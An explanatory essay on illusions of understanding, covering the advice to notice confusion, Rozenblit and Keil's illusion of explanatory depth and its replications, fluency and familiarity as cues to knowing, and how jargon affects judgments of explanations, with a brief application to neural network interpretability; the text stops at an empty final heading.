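# Illusions of understanding: why wrong models often cause no confusion

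## Why would a wrong mental model cause no confusion?

An illusion of understanding is a sense of grasping how something works that goes beyond what the person can explain, predict or do. Psychologists have studied these illusions in students reading textbooks and adults describing household objects. Philosophers of science have asked whether scientists share them, and the same worry applies to research on artificial neural networks, the systems behind modern AI. The illusions also limit the well-known advice to treat confusion as a sign that one's mental model (one's picture of how something works) is wrong. Confusion is the sense that something does not fit what one believes, and it may never appear if the wrong model feels clear.

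Someone who has zipped up a jacket every morning for thirty years might be sure they know that a zipper works by squeezing two rows of teeth together until they grip. According to HowStuffWorks, the teeth actually latch together using hooks and hollows, and the two rows are slightly offset. Sloping edges inside the slider bring the rows together at an angle, so that each hook settles into a hollow on the other side, one after the next. The latched teeth are very hard to pull apart by hand, but a plow-shaped wedge in the same slider parts them easily. If the teeth merely gripped, a good tug on both sides of the jacket should open it, but the wearer has no reason to try. The jacket closes every morning whatever they believe about the teeth, so the belief never feels wrong.

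People may also feel no confusion because they interpret the question differently. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce what it does. Someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. The jacket wearer may hear the question about zippers in the same way and be rightly confident that they can use one, even if they don't know how its parts work.

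### The advice to notice confusion

The advice is best known from "Your Strength as a Rationalist", one of the American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's online essays about reasoning, published on 11 August 2007. Yudkowsky describes a chat room where someone said that a friend with chest pains had called an ambulance, and that the paramedics had said it was nothing and left. He believed that ambulance crews always took such callers to hospital, but he explained away the conflict and replied that the paramedics must have been right. It turned out that the friend had made the story up.

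Yudkowsky concluded that a good reasoner should find a false story more confusing than a true one, and that he had felt confused but dismissed the feeling. He blamed this partly on how faint the feeling is, a slight strain when an alarm would be more useful. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, illustrated the same point with a detective story in *Elementary Skills My Dear Rationalist* (2013). The detective notices that papers near an open window are dry when they should be wet, realises that someone must have opened the window only recently, and steps aside just in time to avoid being hit with a club.

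Both stories assume that there is a feeling to notice. CFAR partly acknowledges the problem, warning that a false belief can go unnoticed and keep misleading the person who holds it, and concludes that people need to become more sensitive to confusion. But greater sensitivity helps only if there is at least some faint confusion to notice. Someone who feels none could follow the advice faithfully and learn nothing from it. Anecdotes are a poor guide to how common this is, because nobody can tell a story about a false belief that they accepted without any confusion and never discovered was false.

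### Four steps from a wrong mental model to felt confusion

For a wrong mental model to make its owner feel confused, four things have to happen:

1. The mental model must predict something definite.
2. Evidence against that prediction must reach the person.
3. The person must register the mismatch.
4. The person must not explain the mismatch away.

*Noticing the Value of Noticing Confusion* (2021) gives an example of how a wrong assumption can cause confusion. A dinner companion gets up from the table, and you assume they have gone for water, because that is nearly always why people get up. This implies that they took their cup, but the cup is still on the tray in plain view. If you see it and don't immediately decide that they must be fetching a second cup, you will feel that something is off.

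All four steps must succeed for a wrong mental model to cause felt confusion, so their chances multiply. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones have, the model causes felt confusion only 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The 0.8 is invented, but it illustrates how steps that are each fairly reliable can together fail more often than not.

**A wrong model may make no definite prediction.** In *Fake Explanations*, another of the 2007 essays, Yudkowsky retells an anecdote from a collection of science jokes. A physics instructor shows students a metal plate next to a hot radiator. The side near the radiator is cool and the far side is warm, and the instructor asks why. Some students suggest air currents or strange metals, and one stammers something about heat conduction. The instructor had turned the plate around before they came in. Heat conduction implies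 that the near side should be warmer, so a student who offers it to explain the opposite is using the words in a way that would fit any result.

In information theory, an outcome that someone gave probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise. A student who is 99% sure that the near side will be warmer gets about 6.6 bits on finding it cool. A student who thinks "heat conduction" fits both results equally well gives each a probability of 50% and gets 1 bit either way, so the impossible-looking plate is no more surprising than a normal one. One reader objected in the comments that heat conduction, unlike magic, has real equations behind it. It does, and a student who applied them would see that they rule out what the instructor is showing, but they don't help a student who knows only the phrase.

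**No contrary evidence.** Even a definite prediction can go unchallenged for years if the person looks only where it holds. In *Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task*, the psychologist Peter Wason (1960) asked people to work out a rule for sequences of three numbers, given that 2-4-6 obeys it. They could propose other sequences and were told whether each one fitted. Someone who suspects "numbers going up by two" tries 8-10-12, is told that it fits, and confidently announces the rule. The actual rule was any three numbers in ascending order, which includes every sequence that goes up by two, so no sequence that fitted the guess could have shown it was wrong. The person would have had to try one that the guess ruled out, such as 20-23-26. According to Yudkowsky's *Positive Bias* (2007), only 21% of Wason's participants found the rule, and later repeats have given figures of around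 20%.

Testing cases that fit one's guess is often the quickest way to disprove it, as a reader of *Positive Bias* pointed out. If the guess is that the third number equals the first minus the second, and the true rule is that it equals their sum, the sequence 4, 6, −2 fits the guess and gets a no straight away. But the strategy can mislead when the truth is broader than the guess, and the person testing cannot tell whether that is the case. The jacket wearer has this problem because they only ever use the slider, and both the wrong account and the right one predict that it will work.

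**People can also see contrary evidence without taking it in.** In *The science of cycology*, Lawson (2006) tested people's knowledge of how bicycles are put together and found frequent, serious mistakes, such as the belief that the chain runs around both wheels. A bicycle like that could hardly steer, because the front wheel has to swivel. Bicycle experts and people who had a real bicycle in front of them during the test made fewer errors, but both groups still made some. Some participants may have had no opinion about the chain until Lawson asked for one, but they had seen many bicycles and still gave an impossible answer.

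Textbooks often illustrate the same failure with trick playing cards, but that evidence is weaker. Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed people cards for a fraction of a second, some in the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red six of spades. Viewers often reported an ordinary card. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication, by Horner and Tung in 2011. The entry reports that the outcome was mixed and that the findings do not fit the idea that people resist incongruities.

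**An explanation can remove the mismatch.** In Yudkowsky's own case, he had a definite expectation about ambulances and felt the strain when he heard a report that contradicted it. The strain went away when he recalled how often his own doctor had been right to stay calm. The National Research Council's *Illusions of Comprehension, Competence, and Remembering* (1994), a review of research on learning and memory, describes a student who fails a test and wails "but I knew the material!" The student may well doubt the fairness of the test before doubting the feeling of having understood. Explaining things away is hard to guard against because the explanation is so often correct. Some tests are unfair, and most people who leave the table without their cup have an ordinary reason.

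### Felt understanding and demonstrated understanding

The failing student feels that they understand the material but does badly on the test. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, argues that only performance should count as understanding. For this philosopher of science, understanding is an ability that consists in knowing what depends on what, which lets a person draw correct conclusions about what would happen if things were different. People can demonstrate it by acting on the thing successfully, predicting what it will do, or explaining it, and in science they must be able to explain it. With a zipper, that might mean fixing a slider that leaves the teeth open behind it, predicting what one missing tooth will do, or explaining why the slider can separate teeth that two strong hands cannot. The more repairs, predictions and "what if" questions a person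 can handle, the more they understand. A good mental model may make the performance possible, but Ylikoski points out that other people judge the model by the performance, not the other way round.

None of these tests settles the matter on its own. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, recall that in the 1690s Isaac Newton correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. But the reason he then gave in words was wrong, and it would have led to wrong answers on slightly different versions of the problem.

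Felt understanding is the sense of knowing how something works, whether or not one does. The National Research Council review describes it as an inference from other cues, though people tend to treat it as a direct measure of what they know. The review adds that a false feeling of comprehension can be as compelling a basis for action as a real measure of comprehension. People also sometimes understand something without feeling that they do.

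Ylikoski, following the psychologist Frank Keil, suggests that the feeling of understanding is useful because it signals when people know enough to stop looking. Nobody has time to understand everything fully, so even an unreliable signal is worth having. But when the feeling comes too early, people stop looking for further evidence, including evidence that would have corrected their mental model. A false feeling of understanding therefore helps prevent confusion.

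An illusion of understanding is a feeling of understanding that exceeds what the person can explain, predict or apply. Someone who admits they have no idea how a jet engine works is ignorant but has no such illusion. They will ask, look it up, or leave the engine alone.

General overconfidence, a tendency to be too sure of one's answers on any subject, is harder to separate from the illusion. The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the sense of understanding is untrustworthy because people are overconfident in general. Ylikoski thinks this argument is weak, since other researchers have challenged both the theory and the methods behind the claim of a general bias. Keil's experiments with household devices do not depend on that claim. Participants overrated how well they could explain mechanisms, such as how a zipper works, but judged fairly accurately how well they knew procedures,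 stories and facts such as capital cities.

### What a neural network is, and what its weights leave out

A neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers using many small units called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number from the layer before it by a weight (a stored number that sets how much that input counts), adds up the results, and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero, to produce its activation. With inputs of 2 and 1 and weights of 0.5 and −3, the total is 1 − 3 = −2, so the activation is 0. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them gradually, over a vast number of examples, until the outputs are right. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, can have many billions of weights, and its developers can read every one of them and calculate every activation for any piece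 of text. This lets them reproduce what the network does, but it doesn't explain how the network does it. Nobody can tell from a weight of −3 whether its neuron helps with arithmetic or with closing a quotation mark, because that depends on what thousands of other neurons do with the result. Even someone with the complete list of weights generally has to run the network to find out how it will respond to a new input, much as the jacket wearer has to pull the slider. Shiffrin and colleagues give ChatGPT as an example of a system that often predicts well and that almost everyone finds hard to understand. Interpretability is the research that tries to explain what a network computes and how. The four steps apply to interpretability researchers because a network keeps producing the same outputs whatever anyone believes about its neurons.

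## What is the illusion of explanatory depth?

The illusion of explanatory depth is people's tendency to overrate how well they understand the way things work. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described it in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). People rated how well they understood a device, such as a zipper, tried to write down how it works, and then rated their understanding lower. Researchers usually measure the illusion by the drop between the two ratings. The drop suggests that people can discover the illusion just by trying to explain something, even if years of using it never made them doubt their understanding.

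### How Rozenblit and Keil measured it

Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the original procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a can opener and a zipper.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, connecting the steps in a chain of causes.
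4. They answered a question that they could get right only if they understood the mechanism.
5. They read an expert's explanation.
6. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

Most later studies use a shorter version, in which people rate an item, explain it and rate it again straight away.

According to Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, the training in the first step showed participants illustrated explanations of a crossbow that would deserve a 1, a 4 and a 7. These examples showed them, before their first rating, that "understanding" meant being able to say how the parts produce the result. Someone who then gives themselves a 5 for zippers can't easily claim afterwards that they only meant they could use one.

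Gaviria and Corredor give an effect size of 0.49, which other researchers calculated from two of the original studies. The average rating fell by about half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average first rating was higher than about 69% of the later ones. An effect that size is easy to miss in a small study, because a researcher comparing two separate groups needs about 64 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

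Ratings fell much less, or hardly at all, when Rozenblit and Keil repeated the exercise with facts, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta. *Knowing the Limits of One's Understanding*, by Candice Mills and Keil (2004), found that children also overrated their understanding of devices but not of procedures. In an example from *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, by Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), explaining how to make chocolate chip cookies doesn't lead people to report that they know less about making them.

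### Why people overrate mechanisms

Rozenblit and Keil suggested several causes. The first is that people mistake what they can see for what they know. Someone holding a can opener can figure out much of how it works by looking at the handle, gear and cutting wheel, and may not notice how much they depend on looking until they have to explain it from memory. In the original studies, people initially rated their understanding higher for devices with a larger share of their parts visible.

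People may also confuse one level of explanation with another. A car slows down because pads press on a disc, the pads press because fluid pushes a piston, and the fluid pushes because the driver's foot has put it under pressure. Someone who knows about the pads has a real explanation of braking, but may mistake it for knowledge of the deeper levels too. Gaviria and Corredor give the example of a person who can name the natural disasters linked to climate change, and who may assume that they also understand how greenhouse gases interact with infrared light.

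The third suggested cause is that an explanation of a mechanism has no obvious end. After explaining how a zipper's teeth latch, one can still ask why the hooks don't slip or why the slider doesn't jam. By contrast, a film's plot ends when the film does, and an answer about a capital city is right or wrong. Without a clear end to an explanation, people have little to check their first rating against and may settle for the first account that comes to mind.

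None of this explains why people overrate their understanding of some mechanisms more than others. Their ratings may depend partly on what they think they ought to know. Gaviria and Corredor had found a larger illusion for topics that people considered it desirable to understand, such as inflation, than for topics like the stock market. But when they tested the idea again in 2024, with 255 students and events from the students' national history, desirability had no direct effect.

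There is also some evidence that people count other people's knowledge as their own. Wilson describes a 2016 experiment in which Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people about made-up phenomena, which no one could have known anything about. People rated their own understanding higher if they heard that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the explanation was easily accessible. Shiffrin and colleagues expect illusions like this to grow as search engines and AI make outside knowledge easier to reach.

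### Knowing what a device does

Some people may give high first ratings because they are thinking of how well they can use a device. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* reports two experiments on this confusion. In the first, 329 undergraduates rated their understanding of 41 devices. Half saw photographs of the whole devices, and half saw photographs with the parts exposed, such as a car with its hood up or a stapler in six pieces. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 for the whole devices and 4.22 with the parts exposed. Ratings were lower with the parts exposed for 40 of the 41 devices, and the exception, a spray bottle, showed almost no difference.

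The second experiment had no photographs. Participants first answered true-or-false questions, either about mechanisms or about what devices do and how to use them. Nobody told them whether their answers were right. Those who got the questions about mechanisms again rated their understanding lower.

So people's ratings of their own understanding can drop by more than a point even when they haven't tried to explain anything. But a lower rating isn't necessarily more accurate, and a photograph of a stapler in pieces might just make staplers look complicated. The students also had no crossbow training, so some of those who saw the whole object may have correctly reported that they could use it. They would have misread the question but been under no illusion.

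Other results support the idea that people confuse function with mechanism. Adam Alter and colleagues found in 2010 that the illusion shrank when they asked people how the parts of a ballpoint pen enable it to work, instead of how the pen works. But Rozenblit and Keil thought the confusion played only a small part. People also overrate their understanding of earthquakes and tides, which have no function to confuse with their mechanism. The illusion looked somewhat larger for devices than for natural phenomena, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

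The finding about visible parts also fits this idea poorly. If seeing the parts makes people think about mechanisms and doubt themselves, they should rate their understanding of devices with visible parts, like bicycles, lower, but they rated it higher. This may be because such devices tend to have fewer parts, and so really are easier to understand. The experiment with photographs avoids this problem, because both groups rated the same devices.

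### Does explaining reveal a particular gap?

The usual explanation for the fall in ratings is that people run into a gap in their knowledge. Someone explaining how a zipper works gets to the slider, has nothing to write, and realises that they know less about zippers than they thought. If this is right, failing to explain a zipper should lower people's ratings of how well they understand zippers, but not of how well they understand snow.

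Meyers and colleagues tested this in three experiments on people recruited online. In the first, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, including a zipper, a helicopter and a piano key. Each then explained one device and re-rated all six. Ratings fell for the device they had explained and also for the other five.

This experiment couldn't show that explaining caused either fall, since people might lower their ratings whenever someone asks them the same question twice. In the second experiment, with 327 people, Meyers and colleagues therefore added a group who copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything, and then rated the devices again. The third experiment, with 264 people, kept the copying task but covered snow, earthquakes, immigration and trade with China as well as two devices.

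Average fall in ratings, in points on a seven-point scale:

| Experiment by Meyers and colleagues | Item the person explained | Items the person did not explain | All items, after copying text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: six devices | 0.39 | 0.54 | no copying group |
| 2: six devices | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3: devices, nature and policy | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

In the second experiment, copying out a description of a bedroom lowered people's ratings of their knowledge about half as much as explaining a device did. The difference was 0.17 of a point, which only just reached statistical significance on a test for an effect in one direction. In the third experiment, the difference was 0.06. Ratings for the items that people hadn't explained fell by 0.27 more after explaining than after copying, so explaining one thing did affect how people rated their knowledge of others.

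Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that explaining something else works better than explaining the item itself, because the pattern varied from item to item. In the third experiment, people who explained a speedometer then rated their understanding of speedometers slightly higher, while their ratings for everything else fell. The same happened with snow.

People who copy out a text may lower their ratings of their own understanding for reasons other than finding a gap by explaining. People tend to give higher answers the first time they answer a question about themselves. They may also take a repeated question as a hint that they exaggerated, or use the extra time to think again. But earlier studies with comparison groups usually found no fall in ratings without an explanation, so it isn't clear how much of the illusion in the older experiments came from rating things twice.

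Uneven dropout may have biased the experiments by Meyers and colleagues. The explaining groups ended up smaller than the copying groups (119 people against 145 in the third experiment), which suggests that more people gave up when they had to explain. If those who left were less inclined to examine their own thinking, those who stayed would have been more willing to lower their ratings. Meyers and colleagues reply that dropout was more uneven in the third experiment than in the second, but the effects were smaller.

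The instructions were also shorter than in the original studies. Participants in the first experiment got no crossbow examples, so they may have decided what "understanding" meant only when they saw how detailed an explanation they had to give. In the next two experiments, the instructions defined understanding as the ability to state how each step causes the next, but still gave no worked example. The effect sizes for the explained item were 0.20, 0.19 and 0.11, less than half of the 0.49 from the original studies, even though the shorter instructions might be expected to exaggerate the fall in ratings by leaving people more room to reinterpret the scale.

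Wilson objects that re-rating all the items together on one page encourages people to compare them. Wilson's own experiment restored the crossbow training and had participants explain six of twelve devices. Wilson predicted that ratings would fall less for the unexplained devices than for the explained ones, but they fell more. The quality of people's explanations didn't affect how far their doubts spread. In a second experiment, ratings were still partly down a week later, including for devices that were new to the participants. Shortened instructions can't explain these results. But Wilson had no group that explained nothing, so rating the devices twice might account for some of the fall.

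### One illusion or general overconfidence?

Meyers and colleagues consider two explanations for the spread. People might have a separate illusion about each mechanism, but failing to explain one, such as a zipper, makes them wonder what else they have wrong. Or they might be overconfident about everything, so failing to explain any one thing lowers all their ratings.

The best evidence against the second explanation comes from ratings for facts and procedures. If people were equally overconfident about everything, or if rating things twice were enough to lower the ratings, the ratings for capital cities and cooking pasta should fall about as much as the ratings for zippers, but they fall less. This is good reason to think that people overrate their knowledge of mechanisms more than other kinds of knowledge, but it doesn't show how they realize they have overrated it. Writing about a zipper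 might show people what they don't know about zippers, or it might make them more modest in general and lower the ratings that were already most inflated.

In an unpublished manuscript from 2015, Scott Roeder and Leif Nelson found that explaining how to boil an egg could lower people's ratings of their knowledge of unrelated things about as much as explaining a mechanism did. This makes the first possibility, that people generalise from a failure to explain, harder to accept, because most people can explain how to boil an egg. Perhaps setting out any process step by step makes people apply a stricter standard to everything else. However, the experiment had no group who explained nothing, and Wilson found the later write-up of this research unclear about which items participants had rated.

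Wilson also raises the possibility of regression to the mean. Some people give themselves a very high or very low rating partly by chance, and are likely to give a less extreme one next time. This would lower high ratings but also raise low ones, so on its own it can't explain why a whole group's average falls.

### Does explaining a policy make people more moderate?

People may hold extreme political views partly because they think they understand policies better than they do. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Philip Fernbach, Todd Rogers and colleagues reported that people who had to explain in detail how a policy would work lowered their ratings of their own understanding and took less extreme positions. Listing reasons for their view had neither effect. This fits the distinction between function and mechanism, because someone can give plenty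 of reasons for wanting a flat tax without thinking about how it would work.

Other researchers have not been able to repeat the effect on people's positions. *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists two attempts and, judging from their abstracts, records both as failed. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) ran three close replications with plans registered in advance, and none of the key effects was statistically significant. Walker and colleagues (2023) ran a larger study and found that people took more extreme positions when they set out their understanding of a policy, the opposite of the original result.

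Sloman, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, defended the idea with Marc-Lluís Vives in *Is Political Extremism Supported by an Illusion of Understanding?* (2022). Gaviria and Corredor cite their work as evidence that the illusion extends to the consequences of policy proposals. That supports the claim that people overrate how well they understand policies, but not the claim that discovering this makes them more moderate, which failed to replicate. Someone might realise that they can't explain how a carbon tax would work and still want one because they think it's fair or trust the people who propose it.

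Failing to explain something may affect whom people listen to. In a 2020 study, Meyers and colleagues asked people about economic issues and then told them what either professional economists or members of the public thought. People who had tried and failed to explain an issue changed their opinions more in response to the economists. Trying to explain how a helicopter takes off had the same effect, so here too people's doubt seems to have spread beyond what they had tried to explain.

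### What survives

It is well established that people lower their ratings of how well they understand devices after trying to explain them. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found this again in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. It is much less certain how much of the fall comes from explaining, and whether people lower their ratings because they have found a particular gap in their understanding.

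Lawson's bicycle study gives stronger evidence that people's understanding is poor, because it compares their answers with real bicycles and doesn't depend on a second rating. Lawson gave 81 people who were not cycling experts a sketch of a bicycle with parts missing, and asked them to draw in the pedals, the chain and the rest of the frame. About 44% made at least one mistake that would have seriously impaired how the bicycle worked. When they only had to pick the correct bicycle from four pictures, 40% still chose at least one wrong answer, so poor drawing wasn't the main reason for the mistakes. Lawson told a second group of 94 beforehand to think about what the pedals and chain do and how a bicycle steers, but they did no better. When another 58 people could look at a real bicycle while they drew, only 16% made a mistake, which suggests that people normally rely heavily on having the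 object in front of them.

Lawson also asked people to rate their knowledge of how bicycles work before and after the test. People who rated themselves higher tended to make fewer mistakes, with a correlation of 0.43 in the first group. But average ratings barely fell after the test, even though more than four in ten people in the first group had just drawn a bicycle that wouldn't work properly. The first group's average went from 4.6 to 4.5 and the second group's from 4.2 to 4.0, and neither change was statistically significant. These averages include people who drew everything correctly, so they may hide larger falls among those who didn't. Some participants also said afterwards that they had known less than they thought.

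## Why do fluency and familiarity feel like comprehension?

People can't inspect their own knowledge directly, so they infer how much they know from cues. Two of the most important are fluency, which is how easily they read, hear, recall or picture something, and familiarity, the sense of having come across it before. Both are usually good cues, because things become easier and more familiar as people learn about them. But a good speaker can make a lecture easy to follow without teaching much, and someone can see thousands of bicycles without learning where the chain goes.

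### How people judge what they know

In a typical experiment on this question, people study pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "tree", and estimate how likely they are to recall the second word when they see the first. A test then shows how accurate their estimates were. *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study* (Koriat, 1997) compares two explanations of how people make these estimates. The first is that studying a pair leaves a trace in memory, and people can sense how strong the trace is. The second, which Koriat favours, is that people can't sense the trace's strength and rely on three kinds of cues instead. Intrinsic cues are features of the material, such as whether the two words are related. Extrinsic cues are the conditions of study, such as how many times a pair came up. Mnemonic cues are the learner's own experiences, including fluency and familiarity.

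The two accounts make different predictions when a cue is misleading about what someone will remember. Koriat describes an experiment in which people studied related word pairs until they had recalled them correctly twice, and unrelated pairs until they had recalled them correctly eight times. They expected to remember the related pairs better, but they later remembered the unrelated ones better. We would expect this mistake if people judge their memory by how naturally two words fit together, but not if they can sense how strong their memories are.

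When people judge what they know by a cue, their judgments are only as good as the link between the cue and their knowledge. Suppose that students' ratings of their own learning correlate at 0.8 with how easy a lesson felt, and that ease correlates at 0.6 with their test scores. If nothing else connects the ratings with the scores, the correlation between them is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. If the ease instead comes entirely from the teacher's pleasant voice and is unrelated to learning, the 0.6 becomes zero, and so does the correlation between ratings and scores. This failure is hard to notice because the ratings still follow the ease as closely as before, so they feel just as trustworthy.

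People can keep relying on a cue even when they know it is unreliable. The National Research Council review describes experiments by Larry Jacoby and Colleen Kelley in which people solved anagrams, such as "fscar", and judged how hard other people would find them. They had already read the solutions to half of the anagrams. They solved those faster and judged them easier for everyone, even when the researchers had warned them about the effect. They avoided the mistake only when they also had to say whether they recognised each solution from the list.

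Another group saw each solution just before its anagram, so they couldn't tell how hard the anagram would have been to solve. They had to use rules instead, such as the idea that uncommon words are harder. Their judgments were even less accurate than those of people whose experience the list had distorted. People may therefore be right to rely on ease most of the time, even though it sometimes misleads them.

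According to the review, people are poor at predicting whether they will remember a word pair when they make the prediction immediately after studying it. If they wait several minutes and see only the first word, their predictions become almost perfect. Right after studying "ocean" and "tree", they still have "tree" in mind, so it seems easy to remember. Students who close a textbook and immediately feel that they know the chapter may be making the same mistake.

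### Familiar questions

Familiarity with a question can make people feel that they know the answer. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) trained people on arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27, repeating the problems so that people gradually memorized some of the answers. Each time a problem appeared, they had to decide quickly whether they could recall its answer or would have to calculate it.

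Schunn, Reder and colleagues explain in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (1997) that people had only 0.85 seconds to decide whether to recall or calculate an answer, to prevent them from recalling it first. They then had 1.4 seconds to start answering if they chose to recall it, and 20 seconds if they chose to calculate. Their choices were usually right. But Reder and Ritter also included trick problems that combined familiar numbers with a different operation, such as adding two numbers they had previously multiplied. People didn't know the answers to these problems, but they were just as likely to think they did as they were for the original problems. How often they had seen the parts of a problem was a better predictor of their feeling of knowing than whether they knew the answer.

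An experiment by Schunn and colleagues suggests that a familiar problem can make people think they can recall the answer even when no answer comes to mind. This makes it less likely that the trick problems misled people only by reminding them of the old answers, though they may have done that too. In the experiment, 25 students chose between recalling and calculating the answer to each problem. Some problems came up repeatedly, but five times out of seven the screen went blank as soon as the student had chosen, so the students got to know these problems without learning many of the answers. If they had been choosing "recall" because an answer was coming to mind, they should have rarely chosen it for these problems, but they chose it about as often as for ordinary problems that they had spent the same total time looking at.

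The students' choices were still accurate overall. On a measure where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect, they scored 0.82 for multiplication and 0.87 for an invented operation. Familiarity usually works as a cue because people who have often seen a question have usually seen its answer too.

Other experiments separated the feeling of knowing from actual recall by making either the question or the answer more familiar. In *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, Schwartz and Metcalfe had people learn word pairs. When people had already rated how pleasant the first word was, they felt more strongly that they knew the second but were no better at recalling it. When they had come up with the second word themselves instead of reading it, they recalled it better but felt no surer that they knew it. The results were less clear with general knowledge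 questions, where earlier exposure to either the question or the answer strengthened the feeling. So people may get some information from the answer itself, though much less than they think.

Fluency can also make a wrong answer feel right. The National Research Council review describes an experiment by Colleen Kelley and Stephen Lindsay in which people read a list of names and then answered questions such as "What was Buffalo Bill's last name?" The answer is Cody, but people who had seen "Hickock" on the list were more likely to give that name, and to give it confidently. The name came to mind quickly, and they took the speed as a sign that they had known it all along, so they had little reason to feel confused.

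### Labels as explanations

These experiments tested memory for facts, and understanding how something works is harder. But people can also mistake familiarity for an explanation. In a 1673 play, Molière mocked a student doctor who says opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which seems to mean only that it puts people to sleep. The students in the radiator story did something similar when they offered "heat conduction" without checking whether it fitted.

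Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *The explanatory effect of a label*, tested whether a name alone makes an explanation more satisfying. In their first experiment, 160 adults read about someone who had behaved strangely. In one story, a man named Randy took an expensive painting from his office because a co-worker had jokingly told him to. Half of the participants read that Randy had a tendency to imitate people and obey commands. The others read the same explanation, but with the tendency named "Depathapy", a word the researchers had invented. Participants found the explanation more satisfying when it included the name. Other researchers later replicated the result, and found that the label still had an effect when people judged the explanation from memory a week later.

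Finding a name explanatory may not be completely unreasonable. Giffin and colleagues found evidence that a name leads people to infer a hidden cause behind the behaviour. This inference is often correct. For example, someone who learns that they are thirsty because of diabetes has learned something about the cause. The name "Depathapy" only seems to offer the same kind of information.

A label may also make an explanation seem better because other people use it. In *Explaining without Information*, Hemmatian and Sloman found that people judged explanations containing a label common in their community to be better, whether or not the label was informative. In later experiments, American political partisans found a circular explanation more informative if they thought that either party commonly used its label. As in the experiment on made-up phenomena, people seem to treat knowledge they believe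 others have as partly their own.

### Does jargon make a bad explanation feel good?

Jargon is a useful test of the cue account because it makes a text less fluent. If people judged explanations only by ease, jargon should make them less satisfying. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 people, in which the effect of jargon depended on how good the explanation was to begin with.

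One of their topics was why some candy gives off light when crushed. A complete explanation was that crushing hard sugar builds up static electricity, which discharges and leads to visible light. A circular one was only that crushing the candy can produce light, and a minimal one fell somewhere in between. The researchers then added jargon, such as a remark about charged leptons colliding, or replaced some of the plain words with it. People rated how satisfying and comprehensible each version was.

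Change in the average rating compared with the version without jargon:

| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon in place of plain words | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon in place of plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

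Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying. Without jargon, they averaged 2.81 for satisfaction, compared with 4.40 for complete explanations, and adding it closed less than half of that gap. Jargon never made an explanation easier to understand, and usually made it harder. People can therefore find an explanation more satisfying even when they also find it harder to follow, which fluency alone can't explain.

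Cruz and Lombrozo think people notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume the jargon fills it. When asked how many gaps an explanation seemed to have, people reported fewer in circular explanations with jargon than in those without it. Invented words, such as "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis", had the same effect, so people can't have been learning anything from the jargon. They probably weren't just impressed by an expert-sounding author either, because jargon made the author seem more expert in complete explanations too, but didn't make those more satisfying.

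The effect shrank when people tried to answer a follow-up question or explain the phenomenon themselves. After writing their own explanation, they lowered their ratings of the circular explanation with jargon by 0.42, but slightly raised their ratings of the one without jargon. In the last experiment, with 421 people, those who had read jargon but didn't use it in their own explanations judged their ability least accurately. They had presumably counted the jargon as part of what they understood.

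Other findings about scientific language have been harder to replicate. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues reported that non-experts found bad explanations of psychological findings more satisfying when they included irrelevant neuroscience, such as brain circuits in the frontal lobe. Later researchers found a similar preference for explanations that refer to a more basic science, such as biological explanations that include unnecessary chemistry. But Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues did not find this preference in three preregistered experiments (*Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, 2025).

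This doesn't directly contradict Cruz and Lombrozo, who found that jargon improved only circular explanations. An experiment that mixes good and bad explanations could easily miss such an effect. But the mixing can't fully explain why the results differ, because Wilson and colleagues used materials similar to the original researchers', and in some cases the same ones. They suggest that the preference may be weaker than people thought and may be changing over time. Cruz and Lombrozo's first three experiments also covered only three topics, so it isn't clear how widely their result applies. There is good evidence that jargon can hide the flaw in a circular explanation, but not that adding a little science makes explanations in general more convincing.

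### Polished lectures

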